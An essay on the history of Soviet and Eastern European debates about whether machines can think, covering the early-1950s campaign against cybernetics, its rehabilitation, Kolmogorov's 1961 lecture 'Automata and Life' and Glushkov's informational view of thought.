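# Soviet and Eastern European debates on whether machines can think and surpass humans

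## How cybernetics was condemned and then adopted in the Soviet Union

From the mid-1950s to the 1980s, mathematicians, philosophers, engineers and writers in the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies argued over whether a machine could think, set its own aims and surpass the people who built it. They treated these questions as part of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948. In the West, the subject soon split into computer science, artificial intelligence, control engineering and other fields. Soviet authors kept using "cybernetics" for all of them, so a 1965 Moscow article on "cybernetics and thought" is usually about what an English reader would call AI.

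Wiener's central idea was feedback. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off accordingly. The resulting change in temperature then affects its next measurement. Wiener held that the same kind of loop guides a hand reaching for a pencil, as the eye and muscles send the brain signals about how far the hand still has to go. Information travels round the loop, and it can be measured without regard to what carries it. Choosing one of *n* equally likely messages takes log₂ *n* binary digits, so one message out of eight carries three. If the messages have unequal probabilities *p*, the average is −Σ *p* log₂ *p* binary digits per message.

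This led naturally to comparing brains with computers. A nerve cell either fires or stays at rest, much as a relay is either on or off, and any binary calculation can be broken down into a series of such yes-or-no choices. The computers of the early 1950s also had memory, and their next step could depend on the last result. They stored their programs as numbers, just like their data, so they could change a program while running it. The dispute was over how far the similarity between brains and computers went.

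### Three doctrines that both sides quoted

Soviet authors had to settle it within dialectical materialism, the official philosophy, and they kept returning to three of its doctrines.

The first is that matter is primary and mind derives from it. There is no soul or vital force. *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kolman and Pekelis, 1968) quotes Lenin's description of consciousness as a function of the "special complex bit of matter" called the human brain.

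The second is the qualitative leap. Matter develops through levels (mechanical, physical, chemical, biological, social), and each level has laws that cannot be fully reduced to those of the level below. Gradual growth in quantity can carry matter from one level to the next, as water warms degree by degree and then boils. Explaining a higher level wholly by a lower one was a serious error to Marxists, who called it "mechanicism".

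The third doctrine, the theory of reflection, comes from Lenin's *Materialism and Empirio-criticism* (1909). According to this theory, consciousness is a reflection of the objective world by highly organised matter. Lenin supposed that all matter has some property akin to reflection and that sensation is a developed form of it. Later Soviet authors added that the human form of reflection grew out of labour and language.

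None of this settles whether a machine can think. If the brain is only matter, some other arrangement of matter might do what it does, but the brain might also be the only arrangement that has made the leap to thought. A believer in thinking machines could say that enough relays would produce such a leap, and an opponent could answer that adding relays never produces anything beyond the mechanical. Reflection, too, is either a matter of degree, with machines somewhere on the scale, or, in its human form, a product of social life that cannot be built into a machine. Soviet commentators called the two camps "cyberneticists" and "philosophers", though many individuals moved between them.

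### The press campaign of 1950 to 1954

For the first five years there was almost no debate, because only opponents of cybernetics could publish. In January 1950 the American magazine *Time* put a computer in military uniform on its cover and asked whether man could build a superman. That May, Boris Agapov, science editor of the Moscow weekly *Literaturnaya gazeta*, mocked Wiener and the American craze for thinking machines. The historian Slava Gerovitch, writing in the magazine *Nautilus*, concludes from Agapov's article that he knew Wiener's ideas only from *Time*. The psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky took the article as an official signal and wrote two attacks of his own, based largely on Agapov's. Libraries withdrew Wiener's book. In 1954 the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience".

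The fullest statement of the case against cybernetics is *Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?* (1953), published under the pseudonym "Materialist" in the country's leading philosophical journal, *Voprosy filosofii* (Questions of Philosophy). Much of it is abuse, but it also contains an argument. The London anatomist John Young had called the brain a giant computer with 15 billion cells, where the largest machine then built had 23,000 valves. Materialist objected that the two differ in kind as well as in number of parts, because people design a computer down to the last screw and it can act only on their instructions. The physiologist Ivan Pavlov had shown that speech brings a new principle into human nervous activity, a "second signal system" that lets people abstract and generalise, and Materialist saw nothing like it in a machine that responds to a whistle. Materialist concluded that cyberneticists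 left consciousness out of their account of the mind because they could not ascribe it to a machine.

Materialist argued that cybernetics was mechanicism turning into idealism. Both charges follow from the doctrines, though together they seem incoherent. Materialist considered cybernetics mechanistic because it applied the principles of a computer to organisms and societies, ignoring their different levels. It was also idealist in Lenin's sense, because it exaggerated one side of knowledge until it stood for the whole. Materialist borrowed Lenin's image for this error, a sterile flower on the tree of knowledge. Materialist also made a cruder political charge, that capitalists wanted robots because robots do not strike.

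By one count, the campaign against cybernetics consisted of about ten publications. Shilov and Kitov (2021) reprint eight of them, including the dictionary entry, in *Anatoly Ivanovich Kitov*, a memorial volume for one of the Soviet founders of the field. Baranets and Verevkin (2018), in *The Image of Cybernetics in the Memory of Russian Science*, argue that so few attacks can hardly be called a campaign and that no cyberneticist suffered real repression. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, found no direct evidence that Stalin took part and interprets the attacks more as routine anti-Americanism than as hostility to Wiener's ideas.

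Krushanov (2021), in *Towards the History of Cybernetics in the USSR*, goes further and argues that the philosophers were not to blame at all. Part of the case is a story that a deputy of the computer designer Sergei Lebedev wrote the dictionary entry. This deserves little weight, because it came second-hand from an anonymous informant and even the historian who first printed it did not vouch for it. The small number of articles against cybernetics is a better argument. Unlike genetics, which lost institutes and careers after 1948, cybernetics had no institutes to lose. But a handful of articles in influential publications was enough to take a book off the shelves and keep any reply out of print until 1955.

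### Why military computing went on

None of the critics objected to computers. Materialist praised the machines' speed and freedom from error, and expected them to help in designing bridges and tall buildings. The armed forces needed them for nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and missile defence. Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, describes how computer specialists left "cybernetics" to the philosophers and presented their own work as "machine mathematics", calculation with no bearing on minds or societies.

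In January 1950, four months before Agapov's article, a secret decree assigned two teams to build large electronic computers. Lebedev's small MESM was running in Kiev by December 1951 and was immediately used for military calculations. In a secret 1952 report on the state of Soviet computing, Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh called comparisons between computer and brain "totally absurd". They were not writing for the newspapers, but they may still have been careful because they were writing for officials.

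Because of this separation, engineers wrote "storage" for "memory" and "data" for "information", and a colleague warned Lebedev against using the phrase "logical operations" because logic belonged to philosophy. The separation also left civilian scientists very little time on the machines. The cosmonaut Georgy Grechko, who worked on the Academy's BESM computer in the mid-1950s, recalled that atomic scientists used it by day and rocket designers by night, leaving perhaps five minutes for astronomers.

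### The defence of 1954 and 1955

The reversal began inside the military. Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, found Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the closed library of a computer design bureau in the early 1950s and judged it serious science. He drafted an article and brought in a former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov. The two then recruited Sergei Sobolev, who directed the mathematical work of the atomic project and whose standing made him hard to attack. By Peters's account, Kitov and Lyapunov proposed the article to *Voprosy filosofii* in 1952. The editors agreed, provided the party gave permission, and party officials told the two men to give preparatory public talks first. If that date is right, the journal had already agreed to run a defence when it printed Materialist's attack.

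The talks followed. Kitov spoke up for cybernetics at the Moscow Mathematical Society in the spring of 1954. In November of that year Ernest Kolman gave a public lecture, "What Is Cybernetics?", at the party's Academy of Social Sciences. Kolman was an unlikely ally: a Bolshevik philosopher with some mathematics, who had spent years denouncing mathematicians for ideological faults and had also sat in a Stalinist camp. Few people were better placed to certify that a science was safe. Kolman supplied cybernetics with a respectable ancestry, running from the medieval logician Ramon Llull through Pascal to the Russian mathematician Chebyshev. (Kolman later argued against thinking machines.)

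In August 1955 *Voprosy filosofii* printed "The Main Features of Cybernetics" by Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov, followed directly by Kolman's text. Flores (2022) published an English translation of the three men's paper in *Soviet Cybernetics*. The paper presented cybernetics as a general theory of control with three parts: information theory, the theory of computers as "self-organizing logical processes", and the theory of automatic control. It compared neurons with relays at length and reported that a machine can work out its own further program from a few general principles. Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov wrote that studying the nervous system by building electronic models of it was a thoroughly materialist idea. They argued that the philosophers had made "a serious mistake" in condemning a science because foreign journalists had made a fuss about it.

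The 1955 article stated that "machines do not and certainly never will replace the human brain", any more than an excavator replaces hands. It gave four main reasons. The brain's wiring is partly random, unlike a machine's. The brain survives the loss of cells, while one bad contact can stop a computer. The brain develops itself without limit through creative work, and it sorts and recalls images with a flexibility no machine could fully match. The first two reasons describe the hardware of 1955, and the article qualified the first with the word "nowadays". Only the other two could support "never", and the article gave no argument for them. It is hard to tell whether its authors believed this claim or included it to get the article published. Either way, the article made the question acceptable to discuss and left room for others to argue for a different answer.

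### Adoption, and Turing in Russian

On 10 April 1959 Aksel Berg, an admiral and radar engineer who had been deputy minister of defence, reported on cybernetics to the governing body of the Academy of Sciences. That month it set up a Council on Cybernetics, headed by Berg. He defined the subject as the science of purposeful control over developing processes and promised that it would help find the best route to communism. His case for cybernetics did not include thinking machines, but the council's social science section did cover philosophy, along with economics and psychology. According to Baranets and Verevkin, the council's plan listed 170 research topics in 1962 and 558 in 1975. Wiener's book came out in Russian about ten years after the original. Wiener received a warm welcome when he visited in June 1960, and Soviet authors could read the warnings he gave there about automation as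 criticism of capitalism.

The same year, the state scientific publisher Fizmatgiz published the best-known Western paper on the question, by the British mathematician Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing had proposed replacing "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which. If the machine could do well in this game, Turing saw no good reason to deny that it thinks. The Russian edition was titled *Can a Machine Think?* and had a preface by Sofya Yanovskaya, a Moscow logician whom Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov had thanked for comments on their article. It gave Soviet readers a worked example of a functional definition of thought, which is based on what a system does, regardless of what it is made of. Andrei Kolmogorov, the country's foremost mathematician, took up a definition of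 this kind in a 1961 lecture.

Much of the quarrel that followed appears in two collections for general readers, which Berg and Kolman edited with the science writer Viktor Pekelis. The Academy's press issued *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics* in 1963. *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* followed in 1968, and a US Army centre translated most of it two years later. The second book opens with Kolmogorov's lecture, followed by Kolman's reply, and also includes fiction and an essay by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. In the foreword, Berg and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet prove that an artificial thinking being was possible, and that people who see no essential difference between living and non-living things are as wrong as those who see no connection.

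### What could be printed

Secrecy rules and editors limited what Soviet readers could learn about computers and cybernetics. Glavlit, the agency that guarded state secrets in the press, held up the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers for two years, although its author, Fedor Maiorov, had used only published sources. Officials then allowed a military publisher to issue it as a classified book. Such rules kept the performance of the best Soviet machines out of open discussion in the early years. Editors also altered translations. Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication" appeared in Russian as a theory of electrical signal transmission, with a preface calling cybernetics a pseudo-science. The editor of the 1952 Russian translation of an American handbook, *High-Speed Computing Devices*, announced that the "dubious analogies between people and machines" had been removed.

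From 1955 an author could argue in print that machines would think or that they never would, but not that the mind is immaterial or that dialectical materialism is false. We therefore can't infer from the absence of religious or dualist objections in the Soviet debate how many people held them. Quotations from Lenin are also hard to interpret. Some were included to satisfy editors, but Peters points out that many Soviet scientists found real inspiration in dialectical materialism, and Kolman, looking back in old age on a career of ideological attacks, claimed to have been "sincerely deluded". It is safer to ask whether an argument holds without the quotation.

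By the end of the 1950s, some subjects were more dangerous to discuss than whether machines could think. In 1959 Kitov wrote twice to Nikita Khrushchev to propose a national computer network that would run the economy in peacetime and serve the army in war, and he also criticised the leadership of the Defence Ministry. The party expelled him, and he lost command of the computing centre he had founded.

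## Kolmogorov's case that artificial thinking beings are possible

On 6 April 1961 Kolmogorov gave a lecture called "Automata and Life" at Moscow State University. He had prepared it for a seminar of mathematics staff and graduate students, but it became a public lecture. A colleague, N. G. Rychkova, wrote it up for the popular magazine *Tekhnika – molodezhi* (Technology for Youth), which published it that October and November. Kolmogorov opened the printed version with five theses of his own and vouched that the rest was correct in everything essential, though some of the wording is Rychkova's. Pospelov and Fet (1998) reprinted the Russian text in *Essays on the History of Computer Science in Russia*.

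Kolmogorov expected a quarrel. When Berg sent an enquiry before the magazine came out, Kolmogorov replied that the unease came from what the theses claimed, not from any defect in Rychkova's account. He added that the editors would listen to Keldysh, by then president of the Academy of Sciences, if Keldysh found publication quite inadmissible. The article appeared, and a year later Berg wrote that machines "do not think and never will think", because only the living nerve cells of a human brain can. Yet Berg helped to edit *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics*, a collection that opens with Kolmogorov's theses and closes with an article of his own.

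In the lecture, Kolmogorov counted himself among the "extremely reckless" cyberneticists, who see no limit in principle to analysing life, including human consciousness, by their methods. He took up three common questions. Can machines reproduce themselves and evolve into much better machines? Can they feel joy, sadness or discontent, or want something? Can they set themselves tasks that their designers never gave them? Some people dismissed the first question by defining a machine as something that humans make afresh each time. Kolmogorov impatiently rejected this move because he thought it excluded an interesting question by definition without answering it.

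### Defining thought by what a system does

Kolmogorov's central argument was that if we define "being alive" or "being able to think" purely by function, we must admit that people can in principle create living and thinking beings. Under his example of such a definition, any material system counts as thinking if one can intelligently discuss the problems of contemporary science or literature with it. No machine in 1961 came near this standard, but with today's language models, whether a machine can meet it has become a practical question.

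Kolmogorov still had to argue that we should define thought by function and that something other than a brain could perform that function. Most of the lecture is about the second claim. He gave two arguments for the first.

One argument starts from Engels's definition of life as a special form of existence of protein bodies. Kolmogorov called this definition progressive and correct as long as it was applied only to life that had developed on Earth. But the space age had begun (Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth six days after the lecture), and travellers might now meet something that had the important properties of living and even thinking beings but was built quite differently. A definition based on material would exclude such a being in advance. Kolmogorov thus tactfully set aside a classic Marxist definition by treating it as limited to Earth rather than wrong.

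Kolmogorov's other argument concerns solipsism, the view that I can be sure of no mind except my own. He admitted that nobody had yet defined will, thought or emotion exactly, but insisted that definitions as rigorous as those of natural science were possible. Anyone who denied this, he argued, would be "unarmed" against the solipsist. I cannot observe another person's thoughts, so I must infer them from behaviour. If behaviour never justifies that inference, I have no more reason to believe in other people's minds than in a machine's.

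An opponent could fairly reply that other people have brains like mine, which supports the inference in their case but not in the machine's. So the original argument shows that observable facts must be able to settle the matter, but not that only facts about behaviour count. Kolmogorov himself looked beyond behaviour. He listed three ways to study higher nervous activity: observing in detail what animals and people do, examining the structure of their brains, and relying on what he called sympathetic understanding. Anyone who watches a cat or dog attentively can tell what it wants without knowing anything about conditioned reflexes. This is harder with birds and fish, though he doubted that it was impossible.

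The Czech philosopher Ladislav Tondl raised a different doubt about the promised definitions. In *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky* (On the Discussion of the Prospects of Cybernetics), Tondl (1963) agreed that an objective study of the brain was the right programme but pointed out that science sometimes abandons a concept instead of defining it. Nobody ever found the exact definition of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought left a burning body. Science might also abandon "will" or "emotion" if each turns out to cover processes that have little in common except how they feel from inside. This is a good objection to Kolmogorov's optimism about definitions, but it does not help those who think machines incapable of thought, because they need the old concepts as much as he did.

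### Minds that do not resemble ours

Kolmogorov knew Turing's imitation game from the Russian edition. He found Turing's version of the question elegant, and simpler and shorter than his own, but not quite to the point. Turing asked whether one could build a machine that nobody could tell from a person, while Kolmogorov wanted to know whether people could create new life, as highly organised as ours but perhaps "completely unlike" it. A machine might fail to pass for human and still think very well, because human habits of speech are only one way a mind can show itself.

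Kolmogorov looked to science fiction for examples, but he thought novelists in general had little inventiveness. He did find Lem's "The Friend" interesting and witty. The story, from the collection *The Invasion from Aldebaran*, is about a machine that wished to rule humanity. The Soviet writer Ivan Yefremov held that all perfect things resemble each other, which implied that a highly organised being must have two eyes and a nose, though perhaps somewhat altered in shape. Kolmogorov asked why such a being should not look like a thin film of mould spread over stones. The mould became the lecture's best-known image, partly because Kolman attacked it in the title of his reply.

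We could not understand the mould through sympathy, so we would have to work out from the outside what it thought and whether it had anything like ideals of beauty. To show how hard this is, Kolmogorov's lecture, which Berg and colleagues reprinted in their 1968 collection, imagined an observer who has no sympathy for human beings and studies them as we study an anthill. The observer could work out what a railway timetable is for, since a person who loses one misses the train. An evening at the theatre would be harder to explain, because the observer would see a crowd gather in a large room, a few people climb on to a platform and make disorderly movements, the rest sit quietly, and then everyone leave. A young mathematician had given Kolmogorov another example, in which people receive bottles of a certain liquid and then begin to gesticulate senselessly. An observer who saw these people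 as machines might wonder whether they had broken down or were pausing in their work.

Kolmogorov wanted a language exact enough to tell these apart, one that would start from behaviour and arrive at a description of the mechanism behind it. He presented this as a continuation of Pavlov's programme, which was shrewd because Materialist had used Pavlov to condemn cybernetics eight years earlier.

### Where purposes come from

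Only three years before the lecture, Kolmogorov saw a fundamental difference between machines and people. In his article "Cybernetics" for the 1958 supplementary volume of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*, he held that machines could take over any strictly limited and formally described area of mental activity, and he denied that any single operation of the brain was too subtle or complex to automate. The difference, he concluded, was that machines carry out only "auxiliary operations" in accordance with goals that people set. He repeated the point in 1959 in a preface to the Russian edition of W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, where he called the purposeful work of machines a mere "technical appendage" to human activity. Tondl also noticed that Kolmogorov, an extreme optimist in 1961, had earlier been sceptical.

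The lecture contains no explicit retraction, but it removes the reason for the line. Textbooks defined cybernetics as the science of control systems and listed having a goal as the first property these systems share. Kolmogorov found this too narrow because it treats goals as assigned in advance and cannot explain how any system came to have one, as living things did. People say that the purpose of heredity is to recreate the species while leaving room for variation and improvement. Kolmogorov asked who set that purpose. He answered that, if one looks at the whole system, the system itself sets the goal of developing, as it weeds out unfit specimens and multiplies the better ones.

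Kolmogorov did not think there was a sharp boundary between acting with a purpose and merely obeying causes. A seed crystal in a suitable medium grows and, in a sense, preserves and reproduces its structure, yet it has no separate organs. He called it an intermediate form and thought such forms were inevitable. He saw it as one of the main tasks of cybernetics to find out how a sufficiently complex system, governed by ordinary causation, naturally develops to the point where we can reasonably describe it as pursuing a goal. He added that the goals themselves change during evolution.

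A plan for a book or long article on the foundations of cybernetics, found among Kolmogorov's papers and published with his letter to Berg, sets out the steps of his argument. It begins with the stability of crystal lattices and of storms, which keep their form while their matter and energy are renewed, then moves through growth and reproduction to organs of control. Next it lists ways in which new kinds of system arise: variation and selection, learning by trial, self-programming, the union of systems into higher ones, and finally programmed systems of the highest level. The plan ends with the words "Artificial living beings".

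If all this is right, people set the goals of the machines built so far, but this need not be true of all machines. Matter has acquired purposes without a designer at least once. Kolman objected that any goals a machine develops still go back to the people who gave it the means to develop them, and he quoted the encyclopedia article against its author. But a goal can belong to a machine even if it originated with people, just as my wish to eat is mine even though it comes from natural selection.

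### The objection from undecidable problems

Mathematicians had a more technical reason for doubting machines. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that can express arithmetic, and whose rules can be applied mechanically, contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. A related result is that no single program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Some concluded that machines can only derive the consequences of a formal system, and that finding the right answer where the system gives none requires human thought.

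Kolmogorov replied that this argument uses an idealised notion of thinking, by which one can just as easily prove that people do not think. It compares the machine with a being who can answer any question correctly and whose brain can carry out formal calculations of unlimited complexity. No such being exists, and he saw no grounds for picturing a person as an infinitely complex organism that holds an infinite number of truths. To reach that state, he joked, humanity would have to settle among the stars, lay out its calculations across infinite space and pass them down through the generations. Then one could credit it with the ability to continue any algorithm without end.

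Tondl concluded more bluntly that neither a machine nor a person will ever solve an algorithmically unsolvable problem. People sometimes make progress on such problems by successive approximation or trial and error. But these methods give answers in particular cases, not a general solution, and machines can use them too.

A subtler form of the objection, which the lecture does not discuss, is that although people cannot answer everything, for any given machine a person can recognise as true the particular statement that the machine cannot prove. Kolmogorov's reply can be extended to cover it. Gödel's theorem shows that the statement is true but unprovable *if* the system is consistent, so to assert the statement, the person must know that the system is consistent. A person may reasonably claim to know this about a small set of axioms, but only the same idealised human could always tell whether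 a system as complicated as a machine that could discuss literature is consistent. This reply has aged better than the lecture's other arguments because it needs no prediction about technology.

### Can a machine that works in steps imitate a skier?

Kolmogorov still had to consider what such a being could be made of. A digital computer consists of many elements, each with only a few possible states. It works in cycles, and an element's next state depends on the earlier states of a fairly small number of others. Animals, by contrast, seem to move and react continuously. Kolmogorov's example was a slalom racer, who has to plan the run as one continuous movement. The path even turns out to be an analytic curve, which is so smooth that any short stretch of it determines the rest.

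He did not regard this as a serious objection to discrete machines. He thought the brain most likely produces the intuition of a continuous line with a discrete mechanism. Near any point, such a curve has the form *y* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + …, and over a short stretch the first few coefficients describe it as closely as a skier could need. A machine that stores only separate numbers can therefore hold the shape of a turn. In 1961 it was a guess that the brain does anything like this, but the argument only requires that a discrete device can approximate a continuous one more finely than nerves and muscles can control a movement.

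The 1958 encyclopedia article had already given engineering reasons to prefer discrete devices. If each sign in a record can take only two values, moderate interference does no harm, because a distorted sign is still recognisable as one or the other. Such a record can last almost indefinitely. Any transformation of it, however complicated, also breaks down into steps that each affect only a few signs. Kolmogorov thought evolution had made wide use of these principles in both heredity and the nervous system.

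A further difficulty was that what a brain does next may be partly random. Kolmogorov thought a machine could imitate this too, although he found the usual method somewhat primitive: programmers prepared a long tape of random numbers and reused it until it was no longer random in any useful sense. He concluded that living organisms interweave discrete and continuous mechanisms, some deterministic and some probabilistic, but that the discrete ones play the leading role, and that nobody had given a sound reason to think them limited in principle.

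### Small, medium and large numbers

Sceptics also objected that the brain's cortex contains about 10¹⁰ nerve cells, and that building a machine with that many parts seemed impossible. Kolmogorov answered that thoughts do not correspond to single cells, and that one cannot imagine a theorem "sitting" in a nerve cell made specially for it. He added that consciousness handles surprisingly little information. A slalom racer takes in and processes more in ten seconds than a mathematician does in forty seconds of intense thought. Modelling the regularities of conscious life might therefore take far fewer elements than modelling the whole brain.

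This is the weakest step in the lecture, because a narrow stream of conscious thought may depend on a great deal of unconscious machinery, much as the skier's few deliberate decisions depend on a trained body. Kolmogorov did not estimate how much machinery thinking needs. His reply shows only that 10¹⁰ may be too high a figure.

Kolmogorov's argument was stronger when he asked what "very many" means. He sorted numbers into classes by what one can do with them in practice. A number is small if one can write out every logical circuit with that many inputs. It is medium if one cannot list the circuits but can go through that many elements one by one. It is large if one cannot go through the elements but can devise a system of names for them. It is superlarge if one cannot even devise such a system, and he thought he would not need numbers of that size.

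Take three switches, each of which can point left or right. They have 2³ = 8 joint positions. Now connect a lamp to them and decide, for each position, whether the lamp is on or off. Eight independent yes-or-no decisions give 2⁸ = 256 different rules, or logical functions, and a patient person could write them all down. With *n* switches the number of rules is 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ, which grows very fast:

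| Switches | Joint positions | Possible rules for the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |

Listing the rules for five switches at one per second would take 136 years, so for a person 3 is a small number and 5 is not. A computer raises this limit only slightly. Six switches allow 2⁶⁴ rules, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a machine listing a billion per second would need nearly 600 years.

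A thousand is a medium number for a person, who can check a thousand parts in turn but not all the ways of connecting them. The number of possible strings of a hundred digits is a large number. It is 10¹⁰⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody will ever go through all these strings, but anyone can pick out a particular one by writing it down.

Kolmogorov concluded that if a problem can be solved only by running through a large number of cases, machines will never solve it, whatever the level of technology or culture. He reached this result without mentioning infinity, and he told cyberneticists that such problems should interest them first of all. Gödel's theorem concerns what a system could never do, even in unlimited time. Real brains and machines run out of time much earlier, and for the same reason, so the limit on time gives people no fundamental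 advantage over machines.

Kolmogorov also concluded that understanding life requires a dialectic of large numbers, not of the infinite. A person is a finite system, but one that might do more things than anyone could ever list. He understood the qualitative leap in the same way, holding that systems of very many elements, each acting purely "arithmetically", can acquire qualitatively new properties. Opponents of thinking machines had relied on the leap to separate mind from mechanism, but Kolmogorov used it to argue for such machines without departing from orthodoxy. He did not show that thought is among the properties that appear when the elements are relays, though his argument about large numbers explains why we could not rule this out by inspecting the parts.

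### Cowboy songs and the machines of 1961

However, Kolmogorov said in the fourth thesis that the real successes of cybernetics were much more modest than popular books claimed, and that accounts of machines composing music or writing verse often rested on an extremely simplified idea of human creative work. He was uneasy about conceding this to opponents. In a covering note to Lyapunov, published with the letter to Berg, he wondered whether it had been sensible to include the thesis in a reply to Berg, since he had written it for discussion among cyberneticists.

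Machine music was his chief example. He criticized a method he had seen in American publications and sometimes in Soviet ones, though he exempted the work of the Soviet researcher Rudolf Zaripov. Programmers store the notes of, say, 70 cowboy songs or hymns in the machine's memory. The machine takes the first four notes of one song, finds every place in the collection where the same four occur in the same order, chooses one at random and copies the note that follows. It then repeats the search with the latest four notes, building a tune one note at a time.

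If the machine matched seven notes instead of four, Kolmogorov said, it would have to sing whichever song it had taken them from to the end, because hardly any two songs share seven notes in a row. If it matched only two, it would have so many continuations to choose from that the result would be a cacophony. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the 70 songs have 50 notes each, drawn evenly from a scale of eight. The collection then has about 3,500 places where a group of notes can start. There are 64 possible pairs, so each appears about 55 times. There are 4,096 possible groups of four, or about one for each place, and more than two million possible groups of seven. Real tunes repeat some phrases, so matching four notes still leaves the machine some choice, but its "creativity" plainly comes from how many notes the programmer tells it to match. Kolmogorov reported with scorn that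 some writers seriously claimed that matching more notes made the machine compose serious classical music and matching fewer made it compose contemporary jazz.

His deeper complaint was that nobody could yet say how a being that wants music differs from one that does not. Until someone can, he held, machine composition models only externals. This is hard to reconcile with a definition of thought by function. If a system counts as thinking because it converses well, then a system should arguably count as composing because its tunes sound good. His best answer would be that the song machine fails on function too, because it can only continue a string of notes, whereas a partner in a discussion of literature has to cope with questions that nobody prepared. But that answer depends on how broad and searching the discussion is, and he does not explain in the lecture how to judge this.

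Kolmogorov was equally critical of colleagues who ignored other sciences. At the Moscow House of Writers he had heard a speaker claim that medicine now belonged to specialists in automatic control, because the important processes in the body are cyclic and obey differential equations. The speaker concluded that doctors should be trained in engineering and mathematics faculties. (Tondl names the mathematician S. A. Stebakov as an advocate of such views.) Kolmogorov thought that control theorists might have something to contribute once they had mastered existing medical knowledge, built up over many centuries.

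Kolmogorov thought cybernetics had concentrated on two extremes of mental life: the conditioned reflex, for which it had simple mathematical models, and formal logic, where it had done well. It had barely studied the huge range between them, which included language and even something as ordinary as how a body computes an accurate movement. No one could yet write down in full the grammar that every speaker of a living language knows, so perfect machine translation was perhaps possible only from and into Latin, which has complete and unambiguous rules.

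Kolmogorov suggested studying how words first worked as signals that set off a reaction, long before people used them to express concepts, and how logic grew out of that. He also suggested studying the early stage of a mathematician's work, when the mathematician has only a wish for a result and a vague guess at how to get it. A machine might help at this stage without replacing anyone, for instance by completing the half-written formulas and rough sketches made during the search, but he found it hard to imagine how to build one.

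### Satisfaction in place of fear

The lecture ends with the feelings that the subject arouses, under the heading "Materialism – It's Wonderful!", which Kolmogorov gladly took from a slogan the magazine had put on the article. He believed that much of the hostility to cybernetics came from an unwillingness to admit that a human being is a material system of finite complexity and very limited perfection, and can therefore be imitated. People found it degrading to think that someone might "encode" a person and telegraph the code to another place. They also feared what an analysis might reveal, for instance that there is no reasonable ground for calling some music noble and other music not.

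He answered that only half-knowledge produces such moods. A full understanding of how people work would include their immense capabilities and the culture that helps them, and would call for admiration. In the theses he added that progress in explaining or modelling creativity does not reduce the value and beauty of what people have created. A sonata is as good as it was before anyone knew how the composer's brain produced it. He concluded the lecture by saying that we should replace our foolish fear of being simulated with enormous satisfaction that human beings, who not very long ago found simple arithmetic lofty and incomprehensible, can create such complex and beautiful things.

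This is persuasive as a reply to wounded dignity, which is all Kolmogorov took the fear of machines to be. But his own argument that an artificial being could have purposes nobody gave it raises a more practical worry, that those purposes might conflict with ours. The machine in "The Friend" has such a purpose, but he praised the story only for its wit.

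## Glushkov and other Soviet scientists on machines that outdo their makers

Kolmogorov argued that people could create thinking beings, but said little about how far such beings might surpass their creators. Viktor Glushkov (1923–1982), director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up that question. He trained as an algebraist, and V. A. Kitov (2023), in *Pioneer of Informatics and Cybernetics*, counts Glushkov's solution of a generalised form of Hilbert's fifth problem among his main achievements. He only later encountered computers, and according to Flores, he loved to say that he first did so in Anatoly Kitov's 1956 book. That same year he took charge of the Kiev laboratory where Lebedev had built the MESM.

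Glushkov wrote about twenty articles on philosophical questions. The best known, "Thinking and Cybernetics", appeared in *Voprosy filosofii* in 1963, a year after he gave a talk with the same title at a summer conference in Moscow. Semkov (1962), in *The Philosophical Questions of Cybernetics*, reported that more than 1,000 people attended the conference. In a survey of Soviet AI research, the CIA (1964) described three questions that divided the participants: whether models can reproduce complex intellectual activity, whether a machine can surpass people at it, even at creative tasks such as posing new problems, and whether a machine can be conscious. Hardly anyone disputed the first, and the third caused the sharpest arguments. Glushkov had the most to say about the first two.

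### Thought as the transformation of words

Glushkov's *Cybernetics, a Powerful Factor in Scientific Technical Progress* (1963), an article for a Ukrainian periodical, started from the fact that numbers can represent any information, whether sight, sound or text. Any rule for processing information, however complex, is a combination of a fairly small number of elementary rules. A universal digital computer can carry out all these elementary rules in any order. Glushkov held that all human intellectual activity ultimately consists of transforming information, so such a computer can in principle do any of it.

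Glushkov argued that everything a system exchanges with the outside world can be written as words in a standard alphabet, so the rules that turn incoming words into outgoing ones describe the system. Some of these rules may involve chance, and some may change other rules as the system gains experience. He allowed that the brain might follow infinitely many rules, but he expected a model with enough of the essential ones to behave as the brain does "on the informational level".

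This way of thinking came naturally to someone who worked on automata theory. When Glushkov arrived in Kiev, engineers designed computers largely by intuition. *Glushkov and His Ideas* (Pikhorovich, 2022) describes Glushkov's decision to turn the design of machines from an art into a science. In automata theory, a designer starts with the desired behaviour and works back to a circuit. For example, a device might read a string of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s so far is odd. It needs two states, "even" and "odd". Each 1 switches the state and each 0 leaves it unchanged. That description is complete, and an engineer can build the device from relays, valves or anything else with two stable positions.

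At the 1962 conference the mathematician A. A. Markov proposed defining cybernetics as the study of causal systems "up to isomorphism". By this definition, two systems count as the same if their parts influence one another in the same pattern. If thinking is such a pattern, whether a system thinks does not depend on what its parts are.

A universal computer can follow any rule that somebody has stated, but nobody could state the rules by which people recognise a handwritten 5, let alone those by which they think of a good question. Glushkov's method for automating a mental process begins with establishing its rules, so he needed rules that change other rules. With these, a programmer can supply a way of learning and leave the machine to find the remaining rules.

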